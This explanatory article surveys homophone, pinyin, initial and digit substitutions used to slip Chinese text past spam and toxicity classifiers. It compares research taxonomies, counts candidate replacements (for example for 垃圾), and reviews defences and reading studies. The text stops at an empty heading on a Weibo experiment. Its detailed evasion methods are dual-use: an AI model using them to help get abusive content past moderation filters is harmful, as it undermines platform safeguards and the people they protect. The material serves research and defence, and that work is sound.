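# Homophone and pinyin substitution attacks on Chinese text classifiers

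## What are homophone and pinyin substitutions?

Homophone and pinyin substitutions change how a Chinese word is written while letting readers recognize the same spoken word. In a homophone substitution, the writer uses other characters that sound the same or nearly the same, as when 垃圾 (lājī, rubbish) becomes 辣鸡 (làjī, spicy chicken). In a pinyin substitution, the writer types the word in Latin letters, as laji or just lj. Chinese internet users do this as a joke, to save keystrokes, and to get posts past a platform's filters. When used to evade filters, these substitutions are attacks on text classifiers, which platforms use to detect spam and abuse. They can work because a classifier that has learned to flag 垃圾 may not recognize 辣鸡 as the same word.

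Much of this writing is harmless. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps that hid complaints inside friendly or meaningless sentences. One review contained the English words "Newspaper eat", which translate back into Chinese as 报吃 (bào chī), roughly how 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī, not tasty) sounds when said fast. Only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews that the researchers read by hand contained coded language of any kind.

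### Characters, syllables and typing

Chinese is written in characters, each of which stands for one syllable and usually has its own meaning. A typical word consists of two to four characters. Writers put no spaces between words, so a program that works with words must first decide where each one begins and ends, a step called segmentation. Other programs skip this step and work character by character. *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which presents a program for attacking Chinese classifiers, points out that small edits damage meaning more in Chinese than in English. An English reader easily recognizes "folish" as "foolish", but deleting 不 (not) from 不好 (bad) leaves 好 (good).

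Chinese characters do not reliably show their pronunciation. Pinyin, the official romanized spelling of Standard Mandarin, does, and children in mainland China learn it at school. It divides a syllable into an optional initial, the opening consonant, and a final, the rest of the syllable. A mark above the vowel gives the tone, or pitch pattern. In 高 (gāo, tall), the initial is g, the final is ao and the bar marks the first of four tones. Tone distinguishes words, as consonants do: mā means mother, má means hemp, mǎ means horse and mà means to scold. Tone-free pinyin omits the marks, so all four are written ma.

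*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026), a test of whether language models grasp how Chinese sounds, grades the similarity of two syllables by whether they share an initial, a final and a tone, which gives eight possible outcomes. Compared with gāo, 糕 (gāo, cake) matches in all three, 告 (gào, tell) in all but the tone, 猫 (māo, cat) in all but the initial, and 牛 (niú, ox) in none. The scale is useful for exact homophones and changes of tone, but it is too coarse for near misses. It counts a change from z to zh the same as a change from g to m, although speakers commonly confuse only the first pair.

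Many characters have more than one reading. For example, 长 is cháng when it means "long" and zhǎng when it means "grow". To avoid such cases, Yue and colleagues took the government's list of 8,105 standard characters and removed every character for which a common software tool gave several readings, which left 5,345. Of the 3,500 most frequent characters, 2,122 remained, so about two in five of the most common characters are ambiguous. Any program that converts text to pinyin has to pick a reading, and if it picks the wrong one, the substitute it proposes may not sound like the original word. *DISC* (2024), a method for correcting Chinese spelling, tries every reading of both characters and keeps the closest match.

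Pinyin also matters because most people use it to type Chinese. The user enters laji on an ordinary keyboard, and the input software offers a menu of words with that spelling. Hardly anyone enters tones, and *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), a survey of automatic correction, traces many wrong-tone mistakes to this. Some input software also treats z and zh, or n and l, as the same sound to help users whose regional accent merges them.

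Most of the resulting typos replace a character with one that sounds the same or similar. In *CSCD-NS* (2022), a collection of spelling errors by native speakers, this was true of over 97% of the wrong characters. In a 2010 count, which *DISC* repeats, 83% of errors were related to pronunciation and 48% to shape; the two overlap because many characters that share a sound also share a component. Input software tends to suggest real words, so the typical mistake is a valid word in the wrong place.

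Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese readers see wrong characters with the right sound so often that they understand the text anyway. That is plausible, but readers may not cope as well with a deliberate attack, because an attacker targets the words that carry the message, while an accidental typo usually sits in an otherwise intact sentence.

### Classifiers, attacks and how to count them

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, for example positive or negative, spam or not spam, toxic or not toxic. A classifier *f* gives text *x* the label *y = f(x)*. It usually computes a confidence score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

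A classifier represents each character or word as a list of numbers learned from its training texts, and a substitution works by changing those numbers. The numbers for 垃圾 come from sentences about rubbish, those for 辣 and 鸡 come from sentences about food, and nothing in them records that 垃圾 and 辣鸡 sound alike. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020), which presents a defence for Chinese toxicity classifiers, gives a more extreme example. 体 and 體 are the simplified and traditional forms of one character, with the same sound and meaning, but a classifier still represents them by different numbers.

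An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it but people still understand the original meaning. If the alteration turns *x* into *xₐ*, the attacker wants *f(xₐ) ≠ y*, where *f* is the classifier and *y* is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. There is no similar formula for preserving meaning, so researchers have to ask readers or assume that small changes don't affect it.

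*Expanding Scope* (2023), which adapts attacks on English classifiers to Chinese, breaks an attack down into a goal, constraints, transformations and a search procedure. Homophone and pinyin substitutions are transformations. They define the candidate set, which is all the replacements an attack may choose from for one character or word. The search procedure determines which words to alter and which candidates to use. Two attacks with the same substitutions can therefore perform very differently, and a high success rate may be due as much to a good search as to the classifier's weakness against homophones.

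What the attacker knows also matters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish two settings in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, the longer journal version of *Argot*. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings and can calculate which words influence its answer most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the answers. Most experiments let the black-box attacker see confidence scores as well as labels. Liu and colleagues mention stricter versions, in which the attacker sees only labels or can make only a limited number of queries. These are closer to the position of an ordinary user, who often learns only whether a post stayed up.

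Three measures recur in this literature, and papers do not always compute them in the same way.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label the attack changes. The detection rate, which is easily confused with it, is the share of toxic texts that a model labels toxic. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 toxic texts in their original wording and 60 after the substitutions, with no text newly caught. The detection rate is now 60%. The substitutions changed 30 labels, so the attack success rate is 30% of all 100 texts, or 33% of the 90 that the classifier originally got right. The ten texts it missed from the start lower the detection rate but don't count as attack successes, so a report should also give the detection rate for the original texts.

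The perturbation rate is the share of characters in a text that the attack changes. 这家店的东西真是垃圾 ("the things in this shop are really rubbish") has ten characters, and replacing 垃圾 with 辣鸡 changes two of them, or 20%. Zhang and colleagues average this rate over successful attacks only. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculate it for every text in their benchmark, CNTP, and keep the average below 30%. Li and colleagues count altered words instead of characters, so their figures can't be converted directly to this rate.

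### The forms of substitution

The mildest form keeps both sound and tone. Wan and colleagues found a reviewer who wrote 虾 (xiā, shrimp) for 瞎 (xiā, here "absurd"). Yue and colleagues rewrite whole idioms this way. For example, 人杰地灵 (rén jié dì líng), a compliment to a place and its people, becomes 仁截帝聆, which is pronounced the same but makes no sense. Anyone who reads the line aloud hears the original, but the text loses the original characters and the clues to meaning they provided.

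Writers have more characters to choose from if the tone can change too. In 辣鸡 for 垃圾, the first syllable changes from first tone (lā) to fourth (là). In 炒鸡 (chǎojī, fried chicken) for 超级 (chāojí, super), both tones differ. A reader who sounds out the characters hears something slightly wrong and has to use the sentence to work out the intended word.

Both are homophone substitutions if a homophone is a character with the same pinyin regardless of tone, but definitions vary. *Chinese Spelling Error Detection Using a Fusion Lattice LSTM* (2019) describes homophone errors as characters with the same pinyin but different tones, such as 交 (jiāo) and 叫 (jiào). *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of disguised insults on the Chinese platform RedNote, requires perfect homophones to match in initial, final and tone, and classes a change of tone as a near-homophone. It reports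 that near-homophones, which by its definition include 辣鸡, are far more common than perfect ones.

In the narrower sense, a near-homophone has slightly different pinyin, and the difference is one that many speakers fail to make or to hear. Some of these pairs differ at the end of the syllable:

- an and ang, as in 饭 (fàn, meal) and 放 (fàng, put)
- in and ing, as in 心 (xīn, heart) and 星 (xīng, star)
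- en and eng, as in 真 (zhēn, real) and 蒸 (zhēng, steam)

Others differ at the beginning:

- z and zh, as in 早 (zǎo, early) and 找 (zhǎo, look for)
- c and ch, as in 草 (cǎo, grass) and 炒 (chǎo, fry)
- s and sh, as in 四 (sì, four) and 是 (shì, is)
- n and l, as in 男 (nán, man) and 蓝 (lán, blue)

Real users also make substitutions that go beyond the list. The popular spelling 灰常 (huīcháng) for 非常 (fēicháng, "very") replaces f with h. The catchphrase 蓝瘦香菇 (lán shòu xiāng gū, "blue thin mushroom") stands for 难受想哭 (nán shòu xiǎng kū, "feel awful, want to cry"), replacing n with l and k with g and changing one tone. Near-homophones preserve less of the sound than the forms above, and how much a reader recovers probably depends on the accents they grew up with.

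Wan and colleagues also distinguish substitutions of all these types by whether the replacement is a real expression. 炒鸡 ("fried chicken") is one, but 灰常 ("grey often") is not. The two kinds were about equally frequent in their data, with 333 reviews containing replacements of the first kind and 292 the second. Unlike a nonsense string, a real expression doesn't look odd, and in a restaurant review 炒鸡 might simply mean fried chicken.

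Full-pinyin substitution replaces characters with their complete romanized spelling, nearly always without tones. Yang and colleagues give the example da ren, which fits both 大人 (dàren, grown-up) and 打人 (dǎrén, hit someone). The spelling becomes more ambiguous if the writer also leaves out the spaces between syllables. Then xian may be the single syllable 先 (xiān, first) or the two syllables of the city 西安 (Xī'ān), which standard pinyin separates with an apostrophe that few people bother to type. Similarly, 我们 (wǒmen, we) becomes "women", which is also an English word. The examples in *TextShield* and CNTP avoid this problem by putting a space between syllables, so they are somewhat easier to decode than what a hurried user might write.

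The pinyin spelling can also be altered. Li and colleagues insert a mark, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters or substitute one. Applied to 生日 (shēngrì, birthday), these edits turn sheng ri into she.ng ri, shen ri, shegn ri or Sheng ri; the substitution in their own example also only capitalizes a letter. A person barely notices a stray full stop, but a filter that searches for the exact string sheng ri will miss the altered version. Deletion is the riskiest of the four because shen is also a correct syllable, so a reader who takes it literally will look for the wrong word.

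Pinyin-initial substitution keeps only the first letter of each syllable, so it loses more information than the other forms. Even the two-letter initials sh, zh and ch are cut to s, z and c. The shortcut is familiar from typing, where entering yyh brings up 音乐会 (yīnyuèhuì, concert) in a menu. Readers of a finished text have no menu, so they must already know the abbreviation or guess it from the rest of the sentence. Yang and colleagues point out that sr fits both 生日 (birthday) and 杀人 (shārén, kill someone). Sounding out the letters doesn't show which is meant.

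Digits, like letters, can represent the sound of a word. For example, 88, pronounced ba ba, is an old way of writing 拜拜 (bye-bye, bai bai in tone-free pinyin). To decode it, a person or program has to use the number's pronunciation and ignore its value.

Finally, writers can mix these methods. They can spell one syllable of 垃圾 in pinyin and replace the other with a homophone, as in la鸡. Wan and colleagues list 好 followed by a lone symbol for the sound c, meaning 好吃 (hǎochī, tasty), which combines an abbreviation with a c/ch swap. They also record a pair of emoji for 辣鸡, which stands for 垃圾, so the reader has to go from picture to word and then by sound to another word. Each added step may be easy, but the reader has to notice that the method changes in the middle of the word.

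### Four ways of sorting them

Studies of these attacks use different sets of categories. Four schemes matter most for interpreting the experimental results, and all but the last include changes unrelated to sound.

Zhang and colleagues' program Argot makes five kinds of change: synonyms, shuffled characters, characters split into their components, characters of similar shape, and "pinyin". In the same year, Li and colleagues defined six kinds, two of them based on sound: PyConvert writes the word in pinyin, and PhoneticSim replaces a character with another of the same pronunciation. The other four insert a meaningless character, split characters, switch to traditional forms or use lookalikes. They report that over 98% of the texts in a collection of real attacks fit one of the six. CNTP groups eight categories under shape, sound and meaning, with three under sound. Guo and colleagues consider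 only substitutions by sound and sort them by whether the replacement appears as Chinese characters (which they call Hanzi), letters, digits or a mixture.

| Form of substitution | Argot, Zhang and colleagues | TextShield, Li and colleagues | CNTP, Yang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sound, same tone | Pinyin | PhoneticSim | Homo | Hanzi |
| Same sound, different tone | Pinyin (tone not specified) | PhoneticSim (tone not specified) | Homo | Hanzi |
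| Near-homophone | Pinyin (an/ang, in/ing, en/eng, z/zh, c/ch, s/sh) | no category | Homo | Hanzi (also n/l) |
| Full pinyin | no category | PyConvert, plain | PY_Full | Alphabet |
| Pinyin with a mark or typing slip | no category | PyConvert, four variants | no category | Alphabet |
| Pinyin initials | no category | no category | PY_Init | Alphabet |
| Digits | no category | no category | no category | Numerical |
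| Mixtures within a word | no category | PhoneticSim with an inserted letter | no category | Mixed |

The names of these substitutions can be misleading. In Argot, "Pinyin" means that the program uses pinyin to look up a replacement made of ordinary characters, so no Latin letters appear in the text. Results for this method therefore belong with those for PhoneticSim and Homo, and they are not evidence about PyConvert or PY_Full. The Alphabet category of Guo and colleagues combines complete spellings with abbreviations. An abbreviation gives the reader much less information than a complete spelling, so a single score for the category may hide a large difference between the two.

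CNTP's Homo category is broader than its main example suggests. Yang and colleagues describe 歪瓜裂枣 (literally "crooked melons and split dates", something misshapen) and its replacement 外挂列早 as sounding the same. They do in pinyin without tones, where both are wai gua lie zao.

The substitution changes wāi guā liè zǎo to wài guà liè zǎo, so the first two syllables differ only in tone. The category therefore includes tone changes as well as exact homophones, and its definition also allows "similar" pronunciations.

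Guo and colleagues object to benchmarks of this kind. They argue that programs that match tone-free pinyin produce simple, predictable replacements and miss the looser ones that people invent. Their own 500 posts come from real users. Of these, 352 have replaced characters, 87 have letters, 32 have digits and 29 have a mixture. These counts do not show how common each form is on RedNote, because the researchers looked for examples of all four and then picked equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive posts. The inoffensive posts are mostly wordplay and typing errors that use the same substitutions without hostile intent, so a classifier that treats every odd spelling as an insult will misclassify them.

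The schemes also differ in how many kinds of change a single result can cover. Argot's main success rates come from attacks that could use all five kinds of change, so they don't measure the effect of sound alone. Liu and colleagues tested that in separate runs that allowed only one kind at a time. In CNTP, each altered text contains one kind of change, which makes it easier to compare homophones with full pinyin and initials on the same sentences.

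## Why does ignoring tone give an attacker so many candidates?

Mandarin has far more characters than syllables, so most characters share their pronunciation with several others. If an attacker ignores tone, the separate groups of characters pronounced mā, má, mǎ and mà merge into one, and an average character has about three times as many possible replacements. In a two-character word, both characters can be replaced, so there are nearly ten times as many candidates.

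### Syllables and characters

Mandarin has about 418 syllables without tone and 1,298 with it, according to *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*. Although there are four main tones, counting tone multiplies the total by only about three because many syllables don't occur in all four. Néng, for instance, has no everyday counterpart in the other tones.

The number of characters depends on the list. China's current standard, the general table of 2013, has 8,105. Huanqiu's *公安部将启用“姓名用字字库” 45个异体字恢复为规范字*, a news report on the table's publication, describes three levels: 3,500 characters for schooling and everyday use, 3,000 less common ones, and 1,605 mostly for names, places, technical terms and the classical texts children read at school.

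Without tone, the table's 8,105 characters share 418 syllables, an average of 19.4 characters per syllable. With tone, there are 1,298 syllables and the average falls to 6.2. Both averages treat every character as having a single reading. *Decoupling recognition and transcription in Mandarin ASR* (2021), a paper on automatic speech recognition, reports similar averages from 90 million sentences, with 23.83 characters per syllable without tone and 7 with it. These are higher, possibly because real text contains characters outside the table and because a character with two readings counts under both.

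### From one character to a word

Suppose that *n₁* characters share the sound of a word's first character and *n₂* share the sound of its second, counting the originals. An attacker can combine any of the first group with any of the second. One of these combinations is the original word, so the number of alternatives is

*n₁ × n₂ − 1*

A syllable corresponds to about 20 characters if tone is ignored and about 6 if it is matched. A two-character word therefore has about 20 × 20 − 1 = 399 alternatives without tone and 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 with it. These counts include strings in which only one character changes. If the attacker changes both, there are 19 × 19 = 361 alternatives without tone and 5 × 5 = 25 with it.

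The totals vary greatly with the character list, but the ratio between them hardly changes. The table below uses unrounded averages. Its last row uses the brain-signal study's figure of roughly 13,000 characters for the whole script.

| Characters counted | Average per syllable, without tone | Average per syllable, with tone | Alternatives for a two-character word, without tone | Alternatives for a two-character word, with tone |
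|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 69 | 6 |
| 8,105 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 375 | 38 |
| 13,000 | 31.1 | 10.0 | 966 | 99 |

The gap grows with word length, because each additional character multiplies it by about 3.1. For a four-character idiom, the averages for the general table give around 141,000 alternatives without tone and 1,500 with it.

A large set of candidates is useful to an attacker because a single success is enough. If each candidate had a 1% chance of fooling a classifier, independently of the others, an attacker who tried 35 would have a 30% chance of finding at least one that works, and one who tried 399 would have a 98% chance. The true advantage is smaller because real candidates are not independent, and a classifier that recognizes one odd spelling of a word may well recognize others. Each attempt also requires a query.

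Zhang and colleagues' program Argot could make five kinds of change to a text, and replacement by sound accounted for the largest share of the changes in its adversarial texts. They attribute this to the large number of options that replacement by sound offers. But the same pattern would appear if classifiers were more vulnerable to replacement by sound than to the other four kinds of change, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is also true.

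### Crowded syllables

The average number of characters per syllable understates the attacker's choice, because characters are spread very unevenly over syllables. *Characterizing Ranked Chinese Syllable-to-Character Mapping Spectrum* (2012) notes that néng has only one character, 能 (can), while tens of characters per syllable are common. In one dictionary of 7,785 characters, 131 have the tone-free pinyin yi, while 22 of the 414 tone-free syllables have a single character each. Shi has so many characters that the linguist Yuen Ren Chao published a story of ninety-odd characters, about a poet who eats lions, in which every character is pronounced shi in some tone.

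An average over syllables gives the crowded yi and the lonely neng the same weight. An attacker, however, starts from a character, and a character is more likely to belong to a crowded syllable simply because most characters do. If a syllable has *n* characters and the whole list has *N*, a character drawn at random belongs to that syllable with probability *n/N*, and its group then has *n* members. Adding up over all syllables gives the average size of the group that a random character belongs to:

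Σ *n* × (*n/N*) = Σ*n²/N*

Suppose a toy language has ten characters and two syllables, and nine of the characters share one syllable. The average syllable has 5 characters. But a random character's syllable has (81 + 1)/10 = 8.2 characters on average, because nine of the ten characters are in the group of nine.

The dictionary figures above give a lower limit on Σ*n²/N* for Mandarin. The plain average is 7,785/414, or 18.8 characters per syllable. If yi has its 131 characters, 22 syllables have one each, and the rest are divided equally among the other 391 syllables, Σ*n²/N* is 21.3. The real value must be higher, since those 391 syllables are far from equal. Σ*n²/N* equals the plain average plus the variance divided by the plain average, so it rises as the group sizes become more uneven. If their standard deviation were as large as their average, it would be double the average, or close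 to 38. A two-character word would then have some 1,400 alternatives instead of about 350.

Some characters are likelier targets than others, and some very common ones have few or no homophones in their own tone. 拿 (ná, take) has practically no everyday homophone in its tone, so an attacker who respects tone has to leave it unchanged. An attacker who ignores tone can use 那 (nà, that), 哪 (nǎ, which) or 纳 (nà, accept). Ignoring tone therefore supplies candidates for characters that had none, as well as enlarging sets that were already adequate.

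### Counting the candidates for 垃圾

The word 垃圾 (lājī, rubbish) illustrates the count. Purple Culture's *Pronunciation of Pinyin lā*, a page from a website for learners of Chinese, lists five common characters with the sound and tone of 垃. Its *Pronunciation of Pinyin là* lists another five in the fourth tone. Many characters are pronounced ji, so this example uses a selection of 38 familiar ones.

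| Syllable | Same tone as in 垃圾 | Other tones |
|---|---|---|
| la | 垃 拉 啦 喇 邋 | 辣 落 蜡 剌 䗶 |
| ji | 圾 机 鸡 基 积 击 激 肌 饥 讥 | 及 级 极 即 急 集 吉 疾 籍 辑 几 己 挤 脊 记 计 技 季 既 继 际 济 寄 纪 绩 迹 忌 剂 |

An attacker who keeps both tones has 5 × 10 − 1 = 49 alternatives, including 拉机 and 啦鸡. Ignoring tone raises this to 10 × 38 − 1 = 379, including the popular 辣鸡. Both totals are too low because the table omits many rarer characters pronounced ji and has no separate entries for la in the second and third tones.

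Of the 379 alternatives, 330 change at least one tone, so a person who picked one at random would change a tone 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues report that changed tones and near misses predominate on RedNote, but this may reflect the larger number of such spellings rather than a preference for wrong tones.

Near-homophones may enlarge the set further, depending on the word and on which sounds a program treats as equal. Argot's six swaps add no candidates here, because neither la nor ji contains any of the sounds involved. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that restores disguised words and also treats n and l as equal. This adds the na characters 那, 哪, 拿, 纳, 娜, 钠, 呐 and 捺, so the first syllable has 18 candidates and the word has 18 × 38 − 1 = 683 alternatives.

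Other words gain many more candidates from near-homophones. In 正常 (zhèngcháng, normal), each syllable contains two confusable sounds. Zheng can become zeng, zhen or zen, and chang can become cang, chan or can. If a program allows both swaps in the same syllable, each character has four possible tone-free spellings, including its own. With 20 characters per spelling, there would be 80 × 80 − 1 = 6,399 alternatives. The real number is lower, partly because zen has hardly any characters. Near-homophones also provide candidates for 能 (néng), which has no homophones even when tone is ignored. Replacing eng with en gives 嫩 (nèn, tender), and replacing n with l gives 冷 (lěng, cold).

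Characters with multiple readings add candidates that readers may not recognize. 给 is normally gěi (give), but it is jǐ in 给予 (jǐyǔ, grant). 系 is usually xì (department) but also jì (tie), and 奇 is qí (strange) but jī in 奇数 (jīshù, odd number). Ma and colleagues connect two characters if any of their readings match, so these three join the ji group and 垃圾 has 18 × 41 − 1 = 737 alternatives. But few people would read 拉给 as lājī, since most would say lāgěi and not recognize 垃圾.

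The original character can cause the same problem. The 长 in 校长 (xiàozhǎng, headmaster) is read cháng in other words, so a program that accepts every reading roughly doubles the candidate set, and the half that sounds like cháng is useless. Readings that differ only in tone add no candidates when the program ignores tone.

Few characters have several readings, but those that do are common in running text. *g2pM* (2020), which presents software for choosing the right reading, found several readings for only 762 of the 17,720 different characters in Chinese Wikipedia (4.3%), but those 762 made up 18.5% of the text. If they were spread evenly, about a third of all two-character words would contain at least one. *Phun-Bench* counts many more characters as ambiguous, about two in five of the most common ones, probably because the software it uses also lists rare and old readings.

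### What shrinks the set in practice

Most of these alternatives are of little use to an attacker who wants people to understand the message. The attacker can rule out rare characters first. In tests of an earlier government list, 3,500 frequent characters covered 99.48% of running text. The other 4,605 characters in the general table greatly enlarge the candidate set, but they are so rare that many readers won't know how to pronounce them, and without the pronunciation they have no clue to the original. In the la group, 䗶 and 剌 fail for this reason. 邋 hardly occurs outside 邋遢 (lāta, slovenly), and most people will read 落 as luò.

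Without these four characters, six remain for la, and 垃圾 has 6 × 38 − 1 = 227 alternatives. If the tone must match, four remain for lā, and the word has 4 × 10 − 1 = 39 alternatives. Restricting the choice to familiar characters shortens both lists, but ignoring tone still makes the set almost six times as large. Ignoring tone may matter most when the lists are short. With only the 3,500 common characters, an average two-character word has about 69 alternatives if tone is ignored and about 6 if it must match, and some words will have none with matching tone.

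Other candidates are unsuitable because they change the meaning of the message. Tone distinguishes 买 (mǎi, buy) from 卖 (mài, sell), so a replacement that ignores tone can reverse a message and still leave a grammatical sentence. Replacing 睡觉 (shuìjiào, sleep) with 水饺 (shuǐjiǎo, dumplings) is harmless if the sentence makes the joke clear, but it may mislead in a sentence about what someone wants after work, where either word could fit. Exact homophones carry the same risk. 期中 (qīzhōng, midterm) and 期终 (qīzhōng, end of term) sound identical, and a student who mistook one for the other would have the wrong date for an exam.

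An attacker can avoid this by preferring strings that are not words, though these look odd. Accepting only real words leaves far fewer candidates, because few of the 379 combinations for 垃圾 mean anything.

Automated attacks often impose a fixed limit as well. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes each character with a code of 11 symbols. Some record the character's initial, final and tone, and the others record its layout, corner shapes and stroke count. The codes for 骛 (wù, gallop) and 鹜 (wù, duck) differ only in the last symbol, which stands for 12 strokes in 骛 and 14 in 鹜. The program compares the sound and shape parts of two codes separately, then keeps only the *k* most similar replacements for each word.

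In such a program, a wider pool can improve the final list without lengthening it. A character with a different tone sounds less like the original but may make up for that by looking more like it. The best *k* out of twenty characters can't be worse, by the program's own measure, than the best *k* out of six.

### Why a wrong tone costs readers little

Experiments suggest that people depend less on tone than on consonants and vowels, at least when they read, so they may still recognize a word after an attacker swaps in a character with the wrong tone. *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin* describes an experiment in which native speakers saw two characters in succession and had to decide whether both had exactly the same pronunciation. They found it extremely difficult to answer "no" for 区 (qū) and 去 (qù), which differ only in tone. Pairs that differed only in the vowel, such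 as 氣 (qì) and 去 (qù), were much easier. In another experiment, hearing a syllable helped people produce the same syllable in a different tone, although it helped more if the tone matched.

These results support the view that the mind stores a syllable and its tone separately, so a character with the wrong tone still activates the right syllable. However, the tasks involved single characters and syllables, so they show that a wrong tone is easy to overlook, but not that a reader who sees 辣鸡 will think of 垃圾.

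Typing in tone-free pinyin gives readers daily practice in doing without tone. The input software's menu also gives an attacker a ready-made set of candidates. *A proposal for a Chinese keyboard for cellphones, smartphones, ipads and tablets* (2013) describes Google's version, which shows five numbered characters at a time and an arrow that leads to more. Anyone who types "ji" and scrolls will find characters in all four tones side by side, without a program or a pronunciation table.

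Context resolves much of the ambiguity that ignoring tone creates. In the speech-recognition paper's 90 million sentences, 99.0% of six-syllable strings with tone corresponded to only one sequence of characters. Without tone, the share was still 97.6%, even though a single syllable matched almost 24 characters on average. These figures somewhat overstate how much context helps, because many six-syllable strings are rare, and a string that occurs only once in a collection can correspond to only one character sequence there.

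A second test in *Decoupling recognition and transcription in Mandarin ASR* avoids that difficulty. It compared two models trained to convert pinyin into characters, one with tone marks and one without. Removing the tones tripled the error rate, from 1.2% of characters to 3.6%, but the model still chose the right character more than 96% of the time.

Both results concern ordinary sentences in neutral pinyin. A disguised text is harder for a person to read because its characters have their own, misleading meanings.

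### The same count from the defender's side

A defender can ignore tone too. Ma and colleagues build a graph whose points are characters, with a line between any two that share a tone-free reading or differ by one of their near-homophone swaps. Every character also has a line to itself, which corresponds to counting the original in *n₁* and *n₂*. Their program compares each stretch of text with a list of toxic words. A stretch matches a listed word if both have the same number of characters and a line joins each character in the stretch to the character at the same position in the word.

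If the attacker and defender treat the same sounds as equal, matching 垃圾 by sound catches the original word and every alternative in the attacker's candidate set. Choosing an unusual candidate doesn't help the attacker, because 辣鸡, 拉级 and 蜡寄 all match equally well. A defender who required the correct tones would miss 330 of the 379 alternatives that ignoring tone produces in the worked example, including 辣鸡, the one people actually use.

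The method misses some substitutions. The graph contains only characters from the texts the researchers used to build it. It doesn't link characters to Latin letters, so the method misses laji and lj, and the equal-length rule excludes contractions such as 报吃 for 不好吃. The method also misses sound confusions that aren't in the graph, such as f and h in 灰常. The defender can add more sounds, but each addition brings in more innocent words.

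The main drawback is that harmless words also match listed ones. Ma and colleagues give the example of 干净 (gānjìng, clean), which matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, someone who argues for the sake of it) once the program ignores tone and treats n and ng as equal. The problem is worse when a listed word has only one character, because every character with the same sound matches it wherever it appears.

The 418 tone-free syllables form about 175,000 possible pairs, compared with about 1.7 million when tone is included. Consider a list of 1,000 two-character words, each with a different pronunciation, and a harmless text of 100 characters, which contains 99 pairs of neighbours. If all syllable pairs were equally common, the list would produce an average of 0.57 accidental matches per text without tone and 0.06 with it, or a false alarm in roughly one text in two instead of one in 17. Real text uses some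 syllables far more than others, so the rate depends heavily on which words are on the list, and allowing for near-homophone swaps raises it. Ma and colleagues use matching only as a first step because, on one of their two test collections, only 11% of the characters it flagged were actually disguised.

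## Can readers still recover the meaning?

Readers can usually follow a text that contains homophones, but they often can't name the words the writer replaced. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) tested both abilities with posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Readers reported difficulty in fewer than 3% of cases, yet they identified all the original words in only 30%. Most other studies measured only readability, so they probably overstate how often readers recover the original words.

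### Does the sound come to mind?

To get from 辣鸡 to 垃圾, a reader has to go from the characters to their sound, then to a different word with a similar sound. Psychologists disagree about whether the first step happens automatically in Chinese. Some think readers reach a character's meaning through its sound. Others think readers go straight from the written form to the meaning, in which case a reader of 辣鸡 would think only of chicken until the sentence stopped making sense. *Mechanisms at the core of the Chinese script invention*, which outlines this debate, adds that English readers activate a word's sound while they are still identifying its letters, whereas Chinese readers have to identify the whole character first.

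Experiments on isolated words give mixed results. *The Processing of Visual and Phonological Configurations* describes one in which people read 肝 (gān, liver) aloud faster if 柑 (gān, mandarin orange), rather than an unrelated character, had appeared 50 or 80 milliseconds before it. But reading a character aloud requires retrieving its sound anyway. When people had to decide whether a two-character string was a real word, seeing a homophone first made no difference.

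Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *An ERP Study on the Role of Phonological Processing*, found signs that readers process the sound of words even when judging their meaning. Participants judged whether pairs of two-character words were related in meaning while the researchers recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually weaker if something has prepared the reader for that word. The N400 was weaker when the two words were homophones. But the participants also judged the same pairs for sound in a separate task, so they may have paid more attention to pronunciation than an ordinary reader would.

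### How much does a wrong character slow reading?

In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 32 young adults as they read sentences. In some sentences, the first character of one two-character word was wrong. The table shows the four versions of one example, 项链 (xiàngliàn, necklace), with reading times averaged over all the test words.

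| Version of the word | Time spent on the word | Time spent on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 项链 | 336 ms | 2,581 ms |
| 项 with a stroke missing | 415 ms | 2,679 ms |
| Lookalike: 顶链 (dǐng, top) | 553 ms | 2,914 ms |
| Homophone: 像链 (xiàng, like) | 603 ms | 3,021 ms |

Homophones disrupted reading most, increasing the time spent on the word by 79% and on the whole sentence by 17%. Even the first glance at a homophone lasted longer than at a lookalike, which suggests that readers recognize a familiar shape before they use a familiar sound.

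The delay did not necessarily cause misunderstanding. Participants answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, although the researchers do not report accuracy for each type of error. Only one sentence in eight contained a homophone error. If the questions were spread evenly across sentences and every wrong answer concerned a sentence with a homophone error, readers would still have answered about 84% of the questions on those sentences correctly. However, they may not have needed to understand the altered word to answer.

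The experiment shows that shape helps more than sound, but it doesn't show whether sound helps at all, because no version used a character that neither looked nor sounded like the original. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Feng and colleagues in 2001, that compared homophones with other wrong characters. Homophones had an advantage, but only late in the processing of the word. Some of them also looked like the correct character, which may explain part of the benefit.

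Participants in the 2023 experiment had no warning that the sentences contained errors, as in most ordinary reading. But their task was easier than decoding an attack in one way, because the second character of the word was always correct. They could still use 链 (chain) as a clue to "necklace", whereas writing 垃圾 as 辣鸡 replaces both characters.

### The Weibo experiment

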